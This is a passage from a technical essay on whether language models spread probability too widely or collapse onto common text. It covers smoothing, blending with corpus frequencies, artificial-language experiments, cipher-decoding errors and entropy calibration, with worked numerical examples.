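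Meng and colleagues also report that perplexity rose as the output became more repetitive. Perplexity is the exponential of log loss, so if they measured it on real text, the collapsed models had a higher log loss than the others. That would match the 70/30 example. If minimizing log loss had caused the collapse, one would expect the collapsed models to have a lower log loss.

Entropy fell along with the loss during training, steeply at first and then more slowly, which has also been offered as evidence for this view. But entropy has to fall when a model learns anything, because an untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens treats them all as about equally likely. Its entropy is about 15.6 bits per token, far above that of real text. The decline would indicate collapse only if it continued below the entropy of the data.

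### When the prompt doesn't identify the author

The remaining claim is about missing information. A prompt rarely reveals who wrote it, and Wang and colleagues point out that training text rarely comes with its author's demographic identity. The best possible prediction is then an average over the kinds of author, a, who might have written the prompt:

$$P(\text{text}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_a P(a\mid\text{prompt})\,P(\text{text}\mid\text{prompt},a)$$

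The most common kind of author has the most weight in this average, even in a perfect model. But the model averages probabilities, so its samples don't have to be a blend of different kinds of author. Suppose that 70% of the possible authors are American and 30% are British. A perfect model writes "color" 70% of the time. If it writes "colour", the context now points to a British author, so it keeps using British spellings. About three samples in ten therefore use British spelling throughout.

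Other features of a text vary more independently. Suppose a passage has ten independent choices, each with a common option at 70%. The average sample takes the common option seven times, and 85% of samples take it at least six times, but two samples make the same ten choices only 0.4% of the time. Most samples from a perfect model would therefore favor the common options while still differing widely from each other. Someone who reads a few of them might well find them typical, but a collapsed model would make the same choices repeatedly.

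Naming a group in the prompt doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Wang and colleagues observe that when a text mentions a demographic identity, its author is at least as likely to be an outsider as a member of the group. If outsiders wrote 80% of the passages that name a group, a perfect model would continue such a passage as an outsider would 80% of the time. The researchers call this "misportrayal", and it requires no amplification, because the model is accurately reproducing text by people other than those the user had in mind. In their studies, prompts with a name typical of Black Americans often produced answers closer to what Black Americans wrote than prompts with the group's label did, which fits this explanation.

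### What would count as regression to the majority

For training itself to have pulled a model toward the majority, a base model sampled at temperature 1, without truncation, would have to give the common option more than its share in the matching data:

$$Q(\text{common option}\mid\text{context})>P(\text{common option}\mid\text{context})$$

Using a base model rules out post-training as the cause, and sampling at temperature 1 rules out the decoder. Comparing the output with the corpus rather than a population survey rules out a skew already in the data. With 1,000 samples and a true share of 70%, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a rise to 84% but not one to 71%. The test also needs many questions, because a model can err in either direction on a single question.

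The hardest part is finding data that match the context. *The One-Word Census* (2026) shows both the value and the difficulty of a frequency comparison. It collected one-word answers from 105 language models in categories such as vegetables. On average, the most popular answer in a category made up 63% of the models' answers. Its share would have been 12% if the models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to how often each word occurs in large corpora.

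The models' answers were far more concentrated than word frequency can explain. But the relevant comparison is with how often people write "carrot" when asked to name a vegetable, which is different from how often the word occurs in general text. The models also differed in size, developer and post-training, so the result can't be attributed to pretraining. The most popular answer was the most frequent word in only 14 of 96 categories. For example, "potato" is about three times as common as "carrot" in the frequency data but made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers.

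*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) proposes another test, checking whether the concentration goes away as a model fits its target better. If low diversity is inherent in language models, more training data from the target distribution may not remove it. If it comes from having too few examples, more data should bring the model's diversity closer to the target's. The paper measures diversity by the collision rate, which is how often two outputs match. It proves that the model's collision rate differs from the target's by at most the square root of the forward KL, KL(target, model).

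In the 70/30 example, two authors give the same answer 58% of the time. Two samples from the model that gives the majority answer 99% probability agree 98% of the time, so the gap is 0.40, while the bound allows 0.88. For the model that gives it 80%, the gap is 0.10 and the bound is 0.17. As forward KL approaches zero, the gap must too, so a model that fits short answers very closely cannot be badly collapsed on them.

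The bound is much less useful for long texts, because KL adds up over tokens. An excess loss of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens. The square root of 5 is more than 2, but two collision rates can differ by at most 1, so at that length the bound allows any degree of collapse.

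## The view that models blend each context with common text

The third account extends the earlier "olive" example, in which a model that could not tell two contexts apart predicted their average. When a model has learned only part of what distinguishes a rare context, its prediction blends what belongs there with what usually follows in similar, more common contexts. Researchers built such blends by hand long before neural networks, because simple language models failed on new text without them.

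### Borrowing from shorter contexts

An n-gram model uses counts to predict each word from the n − 1 words before it. A trigram model (n = 3) sets the probability of "oil" after "virgin olive" to the fraction of times that "oil" follows "virgin olive" in the corpus. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate. It gives zero probability to any three-word sequence that isn't in the corpus, so the log loss is infinite if new text contains one.

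The remedy is smoothing, which takes some probability from the words that the corpus contains in a context and gives it to the others. Adding a small constant to every count moves the prediction toward a uniform distribution, in which all words are equally likely. Interpolation moves it toward the prediction from a shorter context:

$$P(w\mid u,v)=\lambda\,\hat P(w\mid u,v)+(1-\lambda)\,P(w\mid v)$$

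Here P̂ is the next word's share of the counts after the two words u and v, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The prediction from v alone is usually blended in turn with the frequencies of single words. Instead of blending, Katz back-off uses the longer context if the corpus contains the sequence often enough, and the shorter one if not.

Kneser–Ney smoothing subtracts a fixed amount d from every count above zero and redistributes the freed probability using the shorter context's predictions. The freed share is d times the number of different next words, divided by the number of times the context occurs. With d at 0.75, a context that occurs 10 times with four different next words gives up 30% of its probability. One that occurs 10,000 times with 400 different next words gives up 3%, so rare contexts rely more on the shorter context. "Francisco" may be a frequent word, but it nearly always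 follows "San", so it is a poor guess elsewhere. For the shorter context's predictions, Kneser–Ney therefore counts how many different words a word follows rather than how often it occurs.

In *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, Chen and Goodman compared smoothing methods by their log loss on test text, varying the corpus, its size and the value of n. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* reports that later comparisons found that interpolated Kneser–Ney, or a minor variation on it, outperforms all the other methods.

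Some arithmetic suggests why log loss favors using the word frequencies of common text. Suppose a model reserves 5% of its probability for words that the context gives no reason to expect. If it divides this evenly among 50,000 words, each gets a probability of one in a million, and the loss when one appears is 19.9 bits. If it divides the 5% by overall frequency, a word that makes up 1% of all text gets 0.0005, and the loss is only 11 bits. The loss on very rare words is then higher, but they appear less often.

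### One error that fits both descriptions

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. In one small online community, which wrote one in 11 of the relevant texts, people write "lift" 90% of the time and "elevator" 10%. Everyone else writes "elevator" 98% of the time. Over the whole corpus, "lift" has a share of 10% and "elevator" 90%. A model that has only partly learned the community's habits might mix in 20% of this average:

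$$0.8\,(0.9,\;0.1)+0.2\,(0.1,\;0.9)=(0.74,\;0.26)$$

The probability of the majority word rises from 10% to 26%, which raises the entropy of the prediction from 0.47 to 0.83 bits. Someone who measured spread would find overdispersion, and someone who compared the wording with the community's own texts would find drift toward the majority, but both findings would result from the same error of 16 percentage points.

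The table repeats the calculation for other contexts and adds a 20% mixture with a uniform distribution. Each cell gives the probability of "elevator", followed by the entropy in bits.

| True distribution | Mixed with corpus average | Mixed with uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 0.47 | 26%, 0.83 | 18%, 0.68 |
| 50%, 1.00 | 58%, 0.98 | 50%, 1.00 |
| 70%, 0.88 | 74%, 0.83 | 66%, 0.92 |
| 98%, 0.14 | 96.4%, 0.22 | 88.4%, 0.52 |

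Mixing with the corpus average lowers entropy in the evenly divided context and in the one that leans moderately toward "elevator", whereas mixing with a uniform distribution never lowers it. A model that mixes in the corpus average could therefore be too spread out in some contexts and too concentrated in others.

The last row shows that blending moves the share of "elevator" toward the average, which isn't always toward the majority word. Where the share is already 98%, it falls by 1.6 points. In the community's texts it rises by 16 points, but there are ten of the other texts for every one of these, so the changes cancel and the model still writes "elevator" 90% of the time overall. A test that pooled all the texts would show no error. But the model was trained on less of the community's writing and may well blend more there. If it blended only there, the overall share would rise to about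 91.5%.

Decoding temperature also changes the size of the error. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "lift" in the community's context from 74% to 89%, almost the true figure, so the error nearly disappears from the output. In the evenly divided context, the same temperature raises "elevator" from 58% to 66%, which enlarges the error.

### Hewitt, Manning and Liang's smoothing model

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, apply the interpolation formula to neural networks. They treat a model's next-token prediction in a context c as a mixture of the true distribution P and a smoothing distribution S:

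$$Q(w\mid c)=\lambda_c\,P(w\mid c)+(1-\lambda_c)\,S(w\mid c)$$

The mass-covering argument, applied to single words, gives a reason to expect this mixture in a neural network even though nobody builds it in. A model that can't identify exactly which words are impossible in a context has to keep a little probability on every word. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that training for a single pass over the data encourages this, since every step uses text the model hasn't seen before.

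They make three assumptions about the mixture. First, S is close to uniform, so each token's share differs from one over the vocabulary size by at most a small factor. Second, the weight λ stays near 1, for example at 0.8 or above. Third, smoothing is weaker where the true distribution has high entropy h, so a token that the true distribution rules out has probability at most αe<sup>−h</sup>, where α is a constant. They call the idea behind this third condition "probably the most tenuous assumption". They defend it by noting that a context such as the opening word "The" has high entropy because the model has seen many examples of what can follow it.

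To show the harm smoothing can do, they sampled from a 5-gram model with and without uniform smoothing. The smoothed model's text broke down into strings such as "restrainedcombeblow uncle cowork". One impossible word creates a context that never occurred in training, so the next prediction comes from the smoothing distribution alone, and the text stays incoherent.

Their evidence about neural networks is less direct. They compared GPT-2 models of four sizes using MAUVE, an automatic score of how closely samples match human text in quality and variety. Sampling from the full distribution scored 0.845 for GPT-2 Large and 0.882 for GPT-2 XL. Their truncation method, η-sampling, which removes unlikely tokens, raised these scores to 0.935 and 0.942, as one would expect if the models give unlikely tokens too much probability.

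The scores do not show that S is nearly uniform. If S were uniform, with λ at 0.8 or above and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an impossible token would have a probability of at most about 0.000004. Hewitt and colleagues tried fixed cutoffs from 0.0001 to 0.001 in a simpler method called ε-sampling, and even the lowest of these is 25 times as high. Such cutoffs would also remove many tokens that a less uniform S had made too probable, along with some legitimate rare ones.

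Truncation can also cut too much. GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald" at the start of a document, so top-p sampling with p at 0.95 excludes every other continuation, including the surnames of other Donalds.

Truncation can remove errors from uniform smoothing more easily than errors from blending in common text. Uniform smoothing spreads its probability so thinly that each wrong token falls below a low cutoff, and the errors that do appear are scrambled text. Blending in common text can concentrate the misplaced probability on a few words. In the community's texts, "elevator" has a probability of 26%, and any cutoff high enough to remove it would also remove many correct words elsewhere.

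### What networks learn first

The order in which networks learn is one reason to expect them to blend each context with common text. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) measured the KL divergence between models' predictions and simple word statistics during training. The predictions first approached the frequencies of single tokens, then the probabilities of each token given the previous one, and only later became more refined. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes an experiment with five small GPT-2 models in which this sequence continued at least to five-token patterns.

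*The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) found that models favored frequent words early in training and later weighed frequency against context. On three grammatical phenomena, a tiny GPT-2 began at 0% accuracy. Guessing would have given 50%, so the model must have consistently preferred the wrong answer. Its accuracy rose as training went on.

The network may still be early in learning a rare context when pretraining ends. Its predictions there would resemble those it makes from a shorter, more common context, much as in back-off. Extending the account of early training to rare contexts is an inference, though it agrees with Cagnetta and colleagues' argument that limited data restricts how much context a model can use.

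Research on unfamiliar inputs also supports this view. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training data, a network's predictions often approach the best guess it could make without seeing the input. According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), this finding covers eight datasets, both convolutional networks and transformers, and several training objectives, including log loss. The paper adds that networks with unbounded outputs and no normalization layers can diverge instead.

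Without any context, the best next-token prediction under log loss is the overall token frequencies, which are far from uniform. But a strange prompt usually has some familiar parts, and a language model would more plausibly rely on those than on the overall frequencies.

### Errors that lean toward likely sentences

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, looked for this lean in tasks with only one right answer. One was rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Their explanation uses Bayes' rule:

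$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right is how well a candidate answer accounts for the ciphertext, and the second is how likely the answer is as a piece of text. If a model could read the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer and the second wouldn't matter. Suppose instead that the model's imperfect reading favors the correct word "chanted" over "changed" by 20 to 1, but "changed" is 100 times as likely in the sentence. The product then favors the wrong word by 5 to 1. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a network's errors should look as if it carried out this calculation, not that it does so.

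This formula multiplies the evidence by common text, so a word that the evidence rules out completely stays at zero, whereas in the mixture that Hewitt and colleagues describe, a common word keeps some probability even when the context rules it out. In both formulas, common text has more influence where the model has less information.

To vary the likelihood of the answer, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with less likely ones to make a second set, and shuffled the second set's words to make a third. They also tested reversing a list of words, decoding Pig Latin, and swapping each article with the word before it. For acronyms, they used common and rare words as the answers. In every task, GPT-4 was less accurate on the least likely answers.

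| Task | Most likely answers | Least likely answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing words | 97% | 53% |
| Decoding Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping articles | 83% | 2% |
| Forming acronyms | 76% | 67% |

Lower accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model's errors favor likelier text. In a more direct test, McCoy and colleagues changed one word of a likely sentence to a similar but implausible one, as in "building a bridge of their owl", and encoded the result in rot-13. When decoding it, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both produced the likelier sentence more often than the correct one. The researchers acknowledge that this tendency is useful when the implausible word is a typing error.

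*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) also tested Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. The likelihood of the answer had a significant effect in all but two combinations of model and task, and in one of those two the model scored 0% throughout. The frequency of the task also mattered. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages correctly at the three most common cipher shifts, but fewer than 3% at any other shift.

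These results are only indirect evidence about base models. The researchers assume that pretraining, as the longest phase, shapes the tested systems most, but they didn't separate its effects from those of post-training. They also sampled at temperature 0, so a wrong word that is only slightly more probable than the right one always produces an error. The smaller models OLMo and Llama 2 failed too often to show any trend.

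Training for reasoning reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated earlier tests on OpenAI's o1-preview. Its accuracy on the shift cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, and it used more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely. Task frequency affected it much less than it affected earlier models. On acronyms, o1-preview scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one, though it used far more tokens on the rare version.

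*Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a prompting method on newer systems, including o3-mini, and found larger gains at uncommon shifts than at common ones. This suggests that rare tasks still had more room for improvement, but it doesn't show whether errors lean toward likely sentences. GPT-4 and o1-preview are now old, so their accuracies are a poor guide to current performance.

### Noise, blending and fixed preferences

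If a model's errors were random noise, they would differ from prompt to prompt and largely cancel over many prompts. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, separate noise from a consistent lean with a simple equation for the log-odds of an answer, which are the logarithm of its probability relative to a reference answer:

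$$\text{log-odds}=\text{shared lean}+\text{evidence in the prompt}+\text{noise}$$

In one experiment, small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models were given random strings of letters as if they were encoded messages and asked which of the 26 possible shifts had produced them. The strings contained no evidence for any shift. All three models still showed clear preferences, with fairly narrow uncertainty, so noise can't be the whole explanation. But each model preferred different shifts. If the preferences came only from how often people write about each shift online, the models would probably agree more.

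The equation gives each model the same bias on every prompt, so it cannot distinguish blending from a fixed preference. A fixed preference for "elevator" would raise that word's share in every context, whereas blending raises it where the true share is below the average and lowers it where the true share is above. Blending should also have less effect as the model learns more about a context, or as the prompt supplies more evidence.

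GPT-4's mistakes fit the blending view better. McCoy and colleagues found that its answers on rot-13, a cipher common online, differed from the correct ones by an average of 3.4 single-letter changes. On the rare rot-10, the average was 68.4, and the answers were often famous quotations unrelated to the message, such as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

Some rot-2 errors leaned toward the wording of the prompt instead. GPT-4 decoded "decision" as "decryption", and a sentence about how a city council worked became one about a code breaker. "Decryption" is much rarer than "decision" in ordinary text, so overall word frequency can't explain the mistake. But the instructions described a cipher, and "decryption" is a likely word in text about ciphers.

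## Where misplaced probability goes in artificial languages

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) measured misplaced probability directly in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*. They used one language model to define an artificial language and trained other models on it. The first model can compute the true probability of any string, so they could compare each learner's estimate with that value.

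### A language with known probabilities

They trained a GPT-2 medium network from scratch on 1.5 million sentences from OpenWebText, a public collection of web text. The artificial language is the distribution of sentences that this network, the source, generates at a temperature of 0.85. They chose that temperature to bring the language's entropy closer to that of a natural language. One of the sentences, "so what's going to happen?", has a log probability of −17.4, or about one in 36 million if the logarithm is natural.

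The learners, or students, were GPT-2 networks and an LSTM, which is a type of recurrent network. Each trained on 1 million sentences from the source, and the researchers kept the version with the lowest log loss on held-out sentences. They then drew 500,000 new sentences and computed an error for each:

$$\text{error}(x)=\log Q(x)-\log P(x)$$

Here P is the artificial language and Q is the student, so a negative error means the student gives the sentence too little probability. The sentences had to be new because students can memorize their training data. By about the fifth pass through that data, GPT-2 medium gave the training sentences almost exactly the right probabilities, whether they were common or rare, but it still gave new sentences too little probability.

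### Real sentences lose probability and scrambled ones gain it

The students gave most new sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. They did not give the most probable sentences too much probability. GPT-2 medium did slightly better than GPT-2 small, but the difference was mostly within the margin of error.

LeBrun and colleagues tested whether the students just needed more data by training some of them on 30 million sentences, all new. The error fell at first and then leveled off. They also took published GPT-2 models pretrained on human text and trained them on the artificial language, but these models still underestimated the probability of most sentences. The table gives the students' perplexity on new sentences.

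| Student | Sentences from the source | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1 million | 36.53 |
| LSTM | 30 million | 35.01 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1 million | 25.42 |
| GPT-2 medium | 30 million | 21.60 |
| GPT-2 large | 30 million | 21.32 |
| GPT-2 medium, already pretrained | 1 million | 20.87 |

The extra data lowered GPT-2 medium's log loss by about 0.23 bits per token. LeBrun and colleagues don't give the perplexity of the language itself, which is the lowest any student could reach, so the table doesn't show how much error remained.

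Probabilities sum to 1, so any probability the real sentences lost must have gone to other strings. To look for it, the researchers altered the 500,000 test sentences in 30 rounds. Each round swapped two tokens in each sentence or deleted, inserted or replaced one, which produced 15 million strings in all. The researchers scored every string with the source and with the GPT-2 medium student that had seen 30 million sentences.

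The student's estimates were about right for lightly damaged sentences and too high for badly damaged ones. Rarity alone does not explain this, because among strings that were equally improbable in the language, the student underestimated the real sentences and overestimated the scrambled ones. It also overestimated most strings of randomly chosen tokens. The researchers found the same pattern in a second language, generated by sampling a pretrained GPT-2 medium at temperature 1. They concluded that such models tend to "spread probability mass too uniformly".

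### Which results are evidence of overdispersion

The underestimation of real sentences is not evidence by itself. Averaging the error over sentences from the language gives

$$\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}=-\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)\le 0$$

This average is minus the forward KL, so it is negative for every imperfect student, whether overdispersed or collapsed. Scoring the student's own samples instead would make the average the reverse KL, which is never negative, and the same student would appear to overestimate.

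The toy corpus shows which results can distinguish the two errors. The table gives the log ratio, in bits, of each model's probability to the true probability for the spread and narrow models introduced earlier.

| | True probability | Spread model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the cat sat" | 0.80 | −0.28 | +0.29 |
| "the cat slept" | 0.19 | −0.34 | −4.25 |
| "cat the sat" | 0.01 | +4.25 | 0 |
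| Average over the corpus | | −0.24 | −0.57 |

Both averages are negative, and both models underestimate the less common good sentence more than the common one, so neither measure distinguishes the two errors. But the narrow model overestimates the most common sentence, while the spread model overestimates the scrambled one. LeBrun and colleagues' student models resemble the spread model in both respects.

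The result for the most probable sentences is weaker than it looks, because the average log ratio can be negative even when their combined probability has risen. Suppose two common sentences each have a true probability of 10%, and a student gives one of them 19% and the other 3%. Their combined probability has risen from 20% to 22%, yet their average log ratio is −0.41 bits. The researchers also plotted the estimates for individual sentences, and most were too low, which makes a large gain in combined probability less likely.

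A sentence's probability also depends heavily on its length. The fragment "anticipating experience" has a log probability of −21.7 in the artificial language, while an ordinary sentence about taking advantage of some ideas has −53.1, so the most probable sentences are mostly short. The majority-text view is about common wording in texts of any length, and a student could overuse such wording in long sentences without making the shortest sentences more probable. Testing for this would require comparing common and unusual wording in sentences of the same length.

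The scrambled strings don't show what kind of smoothing caused the excess. A student that mixed each prediction with a uniform distribution would overestimate their probability, but a student that blended in common text might too, since a random token is sometimes a common word. A better test of blending would be to replace words with others that are common in similar contexts, such as changing "olive branch" to "olive oil".

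### How much probability do the scrambled strings hold?

A student can greatly overestimate the probability of each scrambled string and still rarely produce one. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>47</sup> strings of ten tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. Suppose the language gives each nonsense string a probability of 10<sup>−65</sup> and the student gives it 10<sup>−52</sup>. The student overestimates each string's probability by a factor of ten trillion, but together the strings make up only 0.001% of its output. If it gave each of them 10<sup>−48</sup>, they would make up 10%. An average log ratio is not enough to tell which case applies.

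The total amount of misplaced probability is easier to estimate, because it equals what the real sentences have lost:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\right)$$

The total variation distance is the share of a student's probability that is misplaced. If a student assigned every sentence in a large test sample half its true probability, about half of the student's probability would be misplaced. LeBrun and colleagues could have estimated this share from their 500,000 test scores, but they report average log ratios instead. The share alone would not show how much probability went to nonsense, because some could have gone to readable sentences that the source rarely produces.

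There is one kind of impossible string for which researchers have estimated the total. A tokenizer always divides a text into tokens in the same way, so training data contain only this standard division. GPT-2's tokenizer has a single token for "the", for example, but a model could also write the word as "t" followed by "he". Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, estimated how often models do this. If Z is the probability that a model's output uses only standard divisions, ruling out all other output lowers the log loss by

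$$-\log_2 Z \text{ bits per string}$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, which is far larger than LeBrun and colleagues' student models, this lowered the log loss on short news texts from 161.5 to 160.1 bits per string. The 1.4-bit reduction means Z is about 0.38, so the model put about 62% of its probability on strings that could never occur in its training data. The reductions for the six models tested imply shares between about 43% and 75%.

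Over 256 tokens, a leak of about 0.4% per token would be enough to put 62% of the probability on impossible token sequences. Forward KL hardly penalizes this, since removing all the impossible sequences improved Llama's log loss by less than 1%. Readers would not notice the error either, because "t" followed by "he" still reads as "the". The estimates are approximate, because the test for standard tokenization is sometimes wrong. They show that a model can put much of its probability on impossible token sequences, but not that it puts as much on scrambled sentences.

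### Students that could have matched the language

LeBrun and colleagues used a GPT-2 medium as their source, so a GPT-2 medium student could in principle have matched it exactly, even with the temperature, which only rescales the scores that enter the softmax. The student's errors must therefore come from limited data or imperfect training. They can't come from a lack of capacity, as they do when a single Gaussian has to cover two clusters. LeBrun and colleagues also expected the possibility of an exact match to make the language easier to learn than a natural one.

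Unfinished training is a plausible cause, because networks start out assigning far too much probability to scrambled strings. The experiment is therefore good evidence of overdispersion in students that haven't finished training, but it doesn't test the claim that a model too simple for its data will be overdispersed however long it trains.

In *Transparency at the Source*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) used a language generated by a grammar rather than a neural network. They derived the grammar's 2.5 million weighted rules from 500,000 sentences from books, then used it to generate 7.5 million sentences. A GPT-2 network with 12.7 million parameters, trained on the generated sentences, reached a perplexity of 192.8, compared with 183.1 for the grammar itself. The difference is only about 0.05 nats per token, but it adds up to about 0.8 nats over a 15-token sentence, so the network would give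 a typical sentence a little less than half its true probability. This estimate is rough because they calculated the grammar's perplexity on only 1,100 tokens. They also didn't test scrambled strings.

An artificial language may also be too simple. LeBrun and colleagues suspect that theirs is easier to learn than human language because it probably has less structure. They compared four artificial languages made with temperatures from 0.70 to 1.15. Students underestimated sentence probabilities less at higher temperatures, where the language's choices are closer to random, even for sentences with the same true probability.

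Sentence length may explain part of this. Judging by the students' perplexities, a sentence with a log probability of −50 has about 20 tokens in the language with the lowest temperature but about 9 in the one with the highest. Errors can accumulate over more tokens in longer sentences. In a separate test, the error also grew faster with length than it would if each token contributed the average error. Comparing sentences of equal probability therefore doesn't isolate the effect of entropy.

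Impossible strings are also harder to identify in human language than in a tokenizer's output. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, argue that a sentence's probability depends on how often people want to express its message and how often they make mistakes in doing so. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons. A model may therefore be right to give a sentence with one missing letter or word more probability than many correct sentences. A sentence with 30 random changes is unlikely to resemble an ordinary mistake, so the results for badly damaged strings are the most relevant to overdispersion.

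### Do models find the most probable strings?

*Mode recovery in neural autoregressive sequence modeling* (Kulikov, Welleck and Cho, 2021) examined the most probable strings in a language small enough to list completely, with seven tokens and about 12 million possible strings of at most ten tokens. It defined the mode recovery cost as how far down a model's ranking one must go to find all of the language's k most probable strings. In the toy corpus, the two most probable strings are the two good sentences. The mildly narrow model ranks them first and second, so its cost for k = 2 is 2. The spread model ranks the typing error above "the cat slept", so its cost is 3.

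The experiments used three kinds of artificial language. In the first, a randomly initialized LSTM determined the probabilities, so the strings followed regular patterns. In the second, each string's probability was random and unrelated to its content. The third combined the two to imitate a language with patterns and exceptions. Student LSTMs then trained on 500,000 strings from each.

For the random language, the students recovered the top strings about as well as simple counts from the training data did, which suggests memorization. For the patterned language, they sometimes did better than the counts, partly because the source and the students both favored short strings. For the mixed language, they did much worse than the counts. Kulikov and colleagues suggest that the combination of patterns and exceptions makes learning difficult. This fits the blending view, in which a student that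 relies on the general pattern gives too little probability to exceptional strings and too much to other strings that fit the pattern.

Mode recovery cost doesn't show whether a model is too spread out or too concentrated, because it depends only on how the model ranks strings by probability. A model that squared every string's true probability and rescaled the results to sum to 1 would overproduce the most common strings but still have a perfect mode recovery cost. A model's most probable strings also aren't always typical of its training data. Kulikov and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Stahlberg and Byrne, which found that translation models put a large share of their probability on an empty translation, although the training data contained none.

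### A test with a larger source

No study since 2025 appears to have repeated LeBrun and colleagues' tests of rare and scrambled strings with larger models. The closest study is *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models* (Cha and Cho, 2025). Cha and Cho sampled 10 million texts of up to 512 tokens, all beginning with "The", from the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2. They trained a 135-million-parameter student from scratch on these texts, then measured the probability each model assigned to the other's samples.

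The source's texts had an average log probability of −4.01 under the student, and the student's texts averaged −5.60 under the source. These appear to be averages per token. The true distribution predicts its own samples at least as well as any other model, so the source's texts must average −4.01 or higher under the source itself. The student's texts were therefore less probable in the artificial language than the language's own texts, by at least 1.58 nats per token, or a factor of nearly five. If the student had collapsed onto the most probable texts, its samples would have been more probable than the language's own. Because the difference could have been positive or negative, it is stronger evidence of excess spread than an average over real sentences.

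Some of the gap may come from errors that compound as the student generates text, but a second result is harder to explain. Cha and Cho trained a model with 360 million parameters on the source's texts and used its output to train a second small student. At temperature 1, this student's texts scored −4.52, more than one nat better than those of the student trained directly on the source, though it was slightly worse at predicting the source's texts, at −4.05. Cha and Cho attribute such gains to intermediate models that produce less varied text, but they controlled the variety by changing the temperature, so their account doesn't obviously explain such a large gain at temperature 1.

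Lowering the intermediate model's temperature to 0.8 raised the score of the student's texts to −0.79 but lowered the student's score on the source's texts only to −4.35. Training on narrower data made the student's output far more probable in the artificial language and raised its log loss only modestly. Human writing has no source model that can score samples, so studies of entropy calibration instead compare a model's entropy on its own output with its log loss on human text.

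## Entropy of long generated texts

A language model is entropy calibrated if its entropy on its own generations equals its log loss on human text. Log loss averages −log Q(x) over human texts, and the model's entropy averages it over the model's own samples:

$$H(Q)=-\sum_x Q(x)\log Q(x)$$

Anyone who has the model and a collection of human texts can estimate both, without knowing the true probability of any text.

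### What the comparison can show

Log loss is the entropy of the data plus forward KL, so it is never below the entropy of the data. If a model's entropy exceeds its log loss, it also exceeds the entropy of human text, which is direct evidence of overdispersion. Entropy below log loss is weaker evidence of collapse, because the model has less entropy than the data only if the gap is larger than forward KL, which nobody can measure on real text.

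The table gives both quantities, in bits, for the models of the toy corpus.

| | Entropy | Log loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Spread model | 1.26 | 1.02 | +0.24 |
| Narrow model | 0.16 | 1.35 | −1.19 |
| Mildly narrow model | 0.52 | 0.85 | −0.33 |

The comparison doesn't show where the misplaced probability goes. In the "lift" and "elevator" example, the blended prediction for the small community has an entropy of 0.83 bits and a log loss of 0.59, even though all its misplaced probability is on an ordinary word. In the context where 70% of writers use "elevator", the same kind of blending gives an entropy of 0.83 and a log loss of 0.89. Errors in opposite directions could therefore partly cancel in an average over many contexts.

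### How far entropy can drift

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced the measure in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*. They gave four models human text to continue, sampled more than 500 continuations, and measured the entropy of the 700th generated word. The table converts entropy and log loss to perplexity.

| Model | Perplexity on human text | Perplexity after 700 generated words |
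|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| LSTM, Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer, Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 | 23.7 | 61.2 |

GPT-2's entropy rose by about 0.95 nats per token. OpenAI hadn't released the model's training data, so the researchers used several *New York Times* articles as the human text.

They also proved a limit on how far entropy and log loss can differ. If forward KL is at most ε per token, it is at most εT for a text of T tokens. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, uses this total to limit how much any average can differ between human texts and samples. Applied to −log Q, it gives, per token,

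$$|\text{log loss}-\text{entropy}|\le\sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\left(\log M+\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{T}\right)$$

where M is the size of the vocabulary. (The proof first mixes in a very small share of random text, so that no text has a probability near zero.) With an error of only 0.01 nats per token, the square root passes 1 at about 50 tokens. The bound then exceeds log M, the highest entropy that any model can have, so it no longer rules anything out. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) restates this worst case for long generations.

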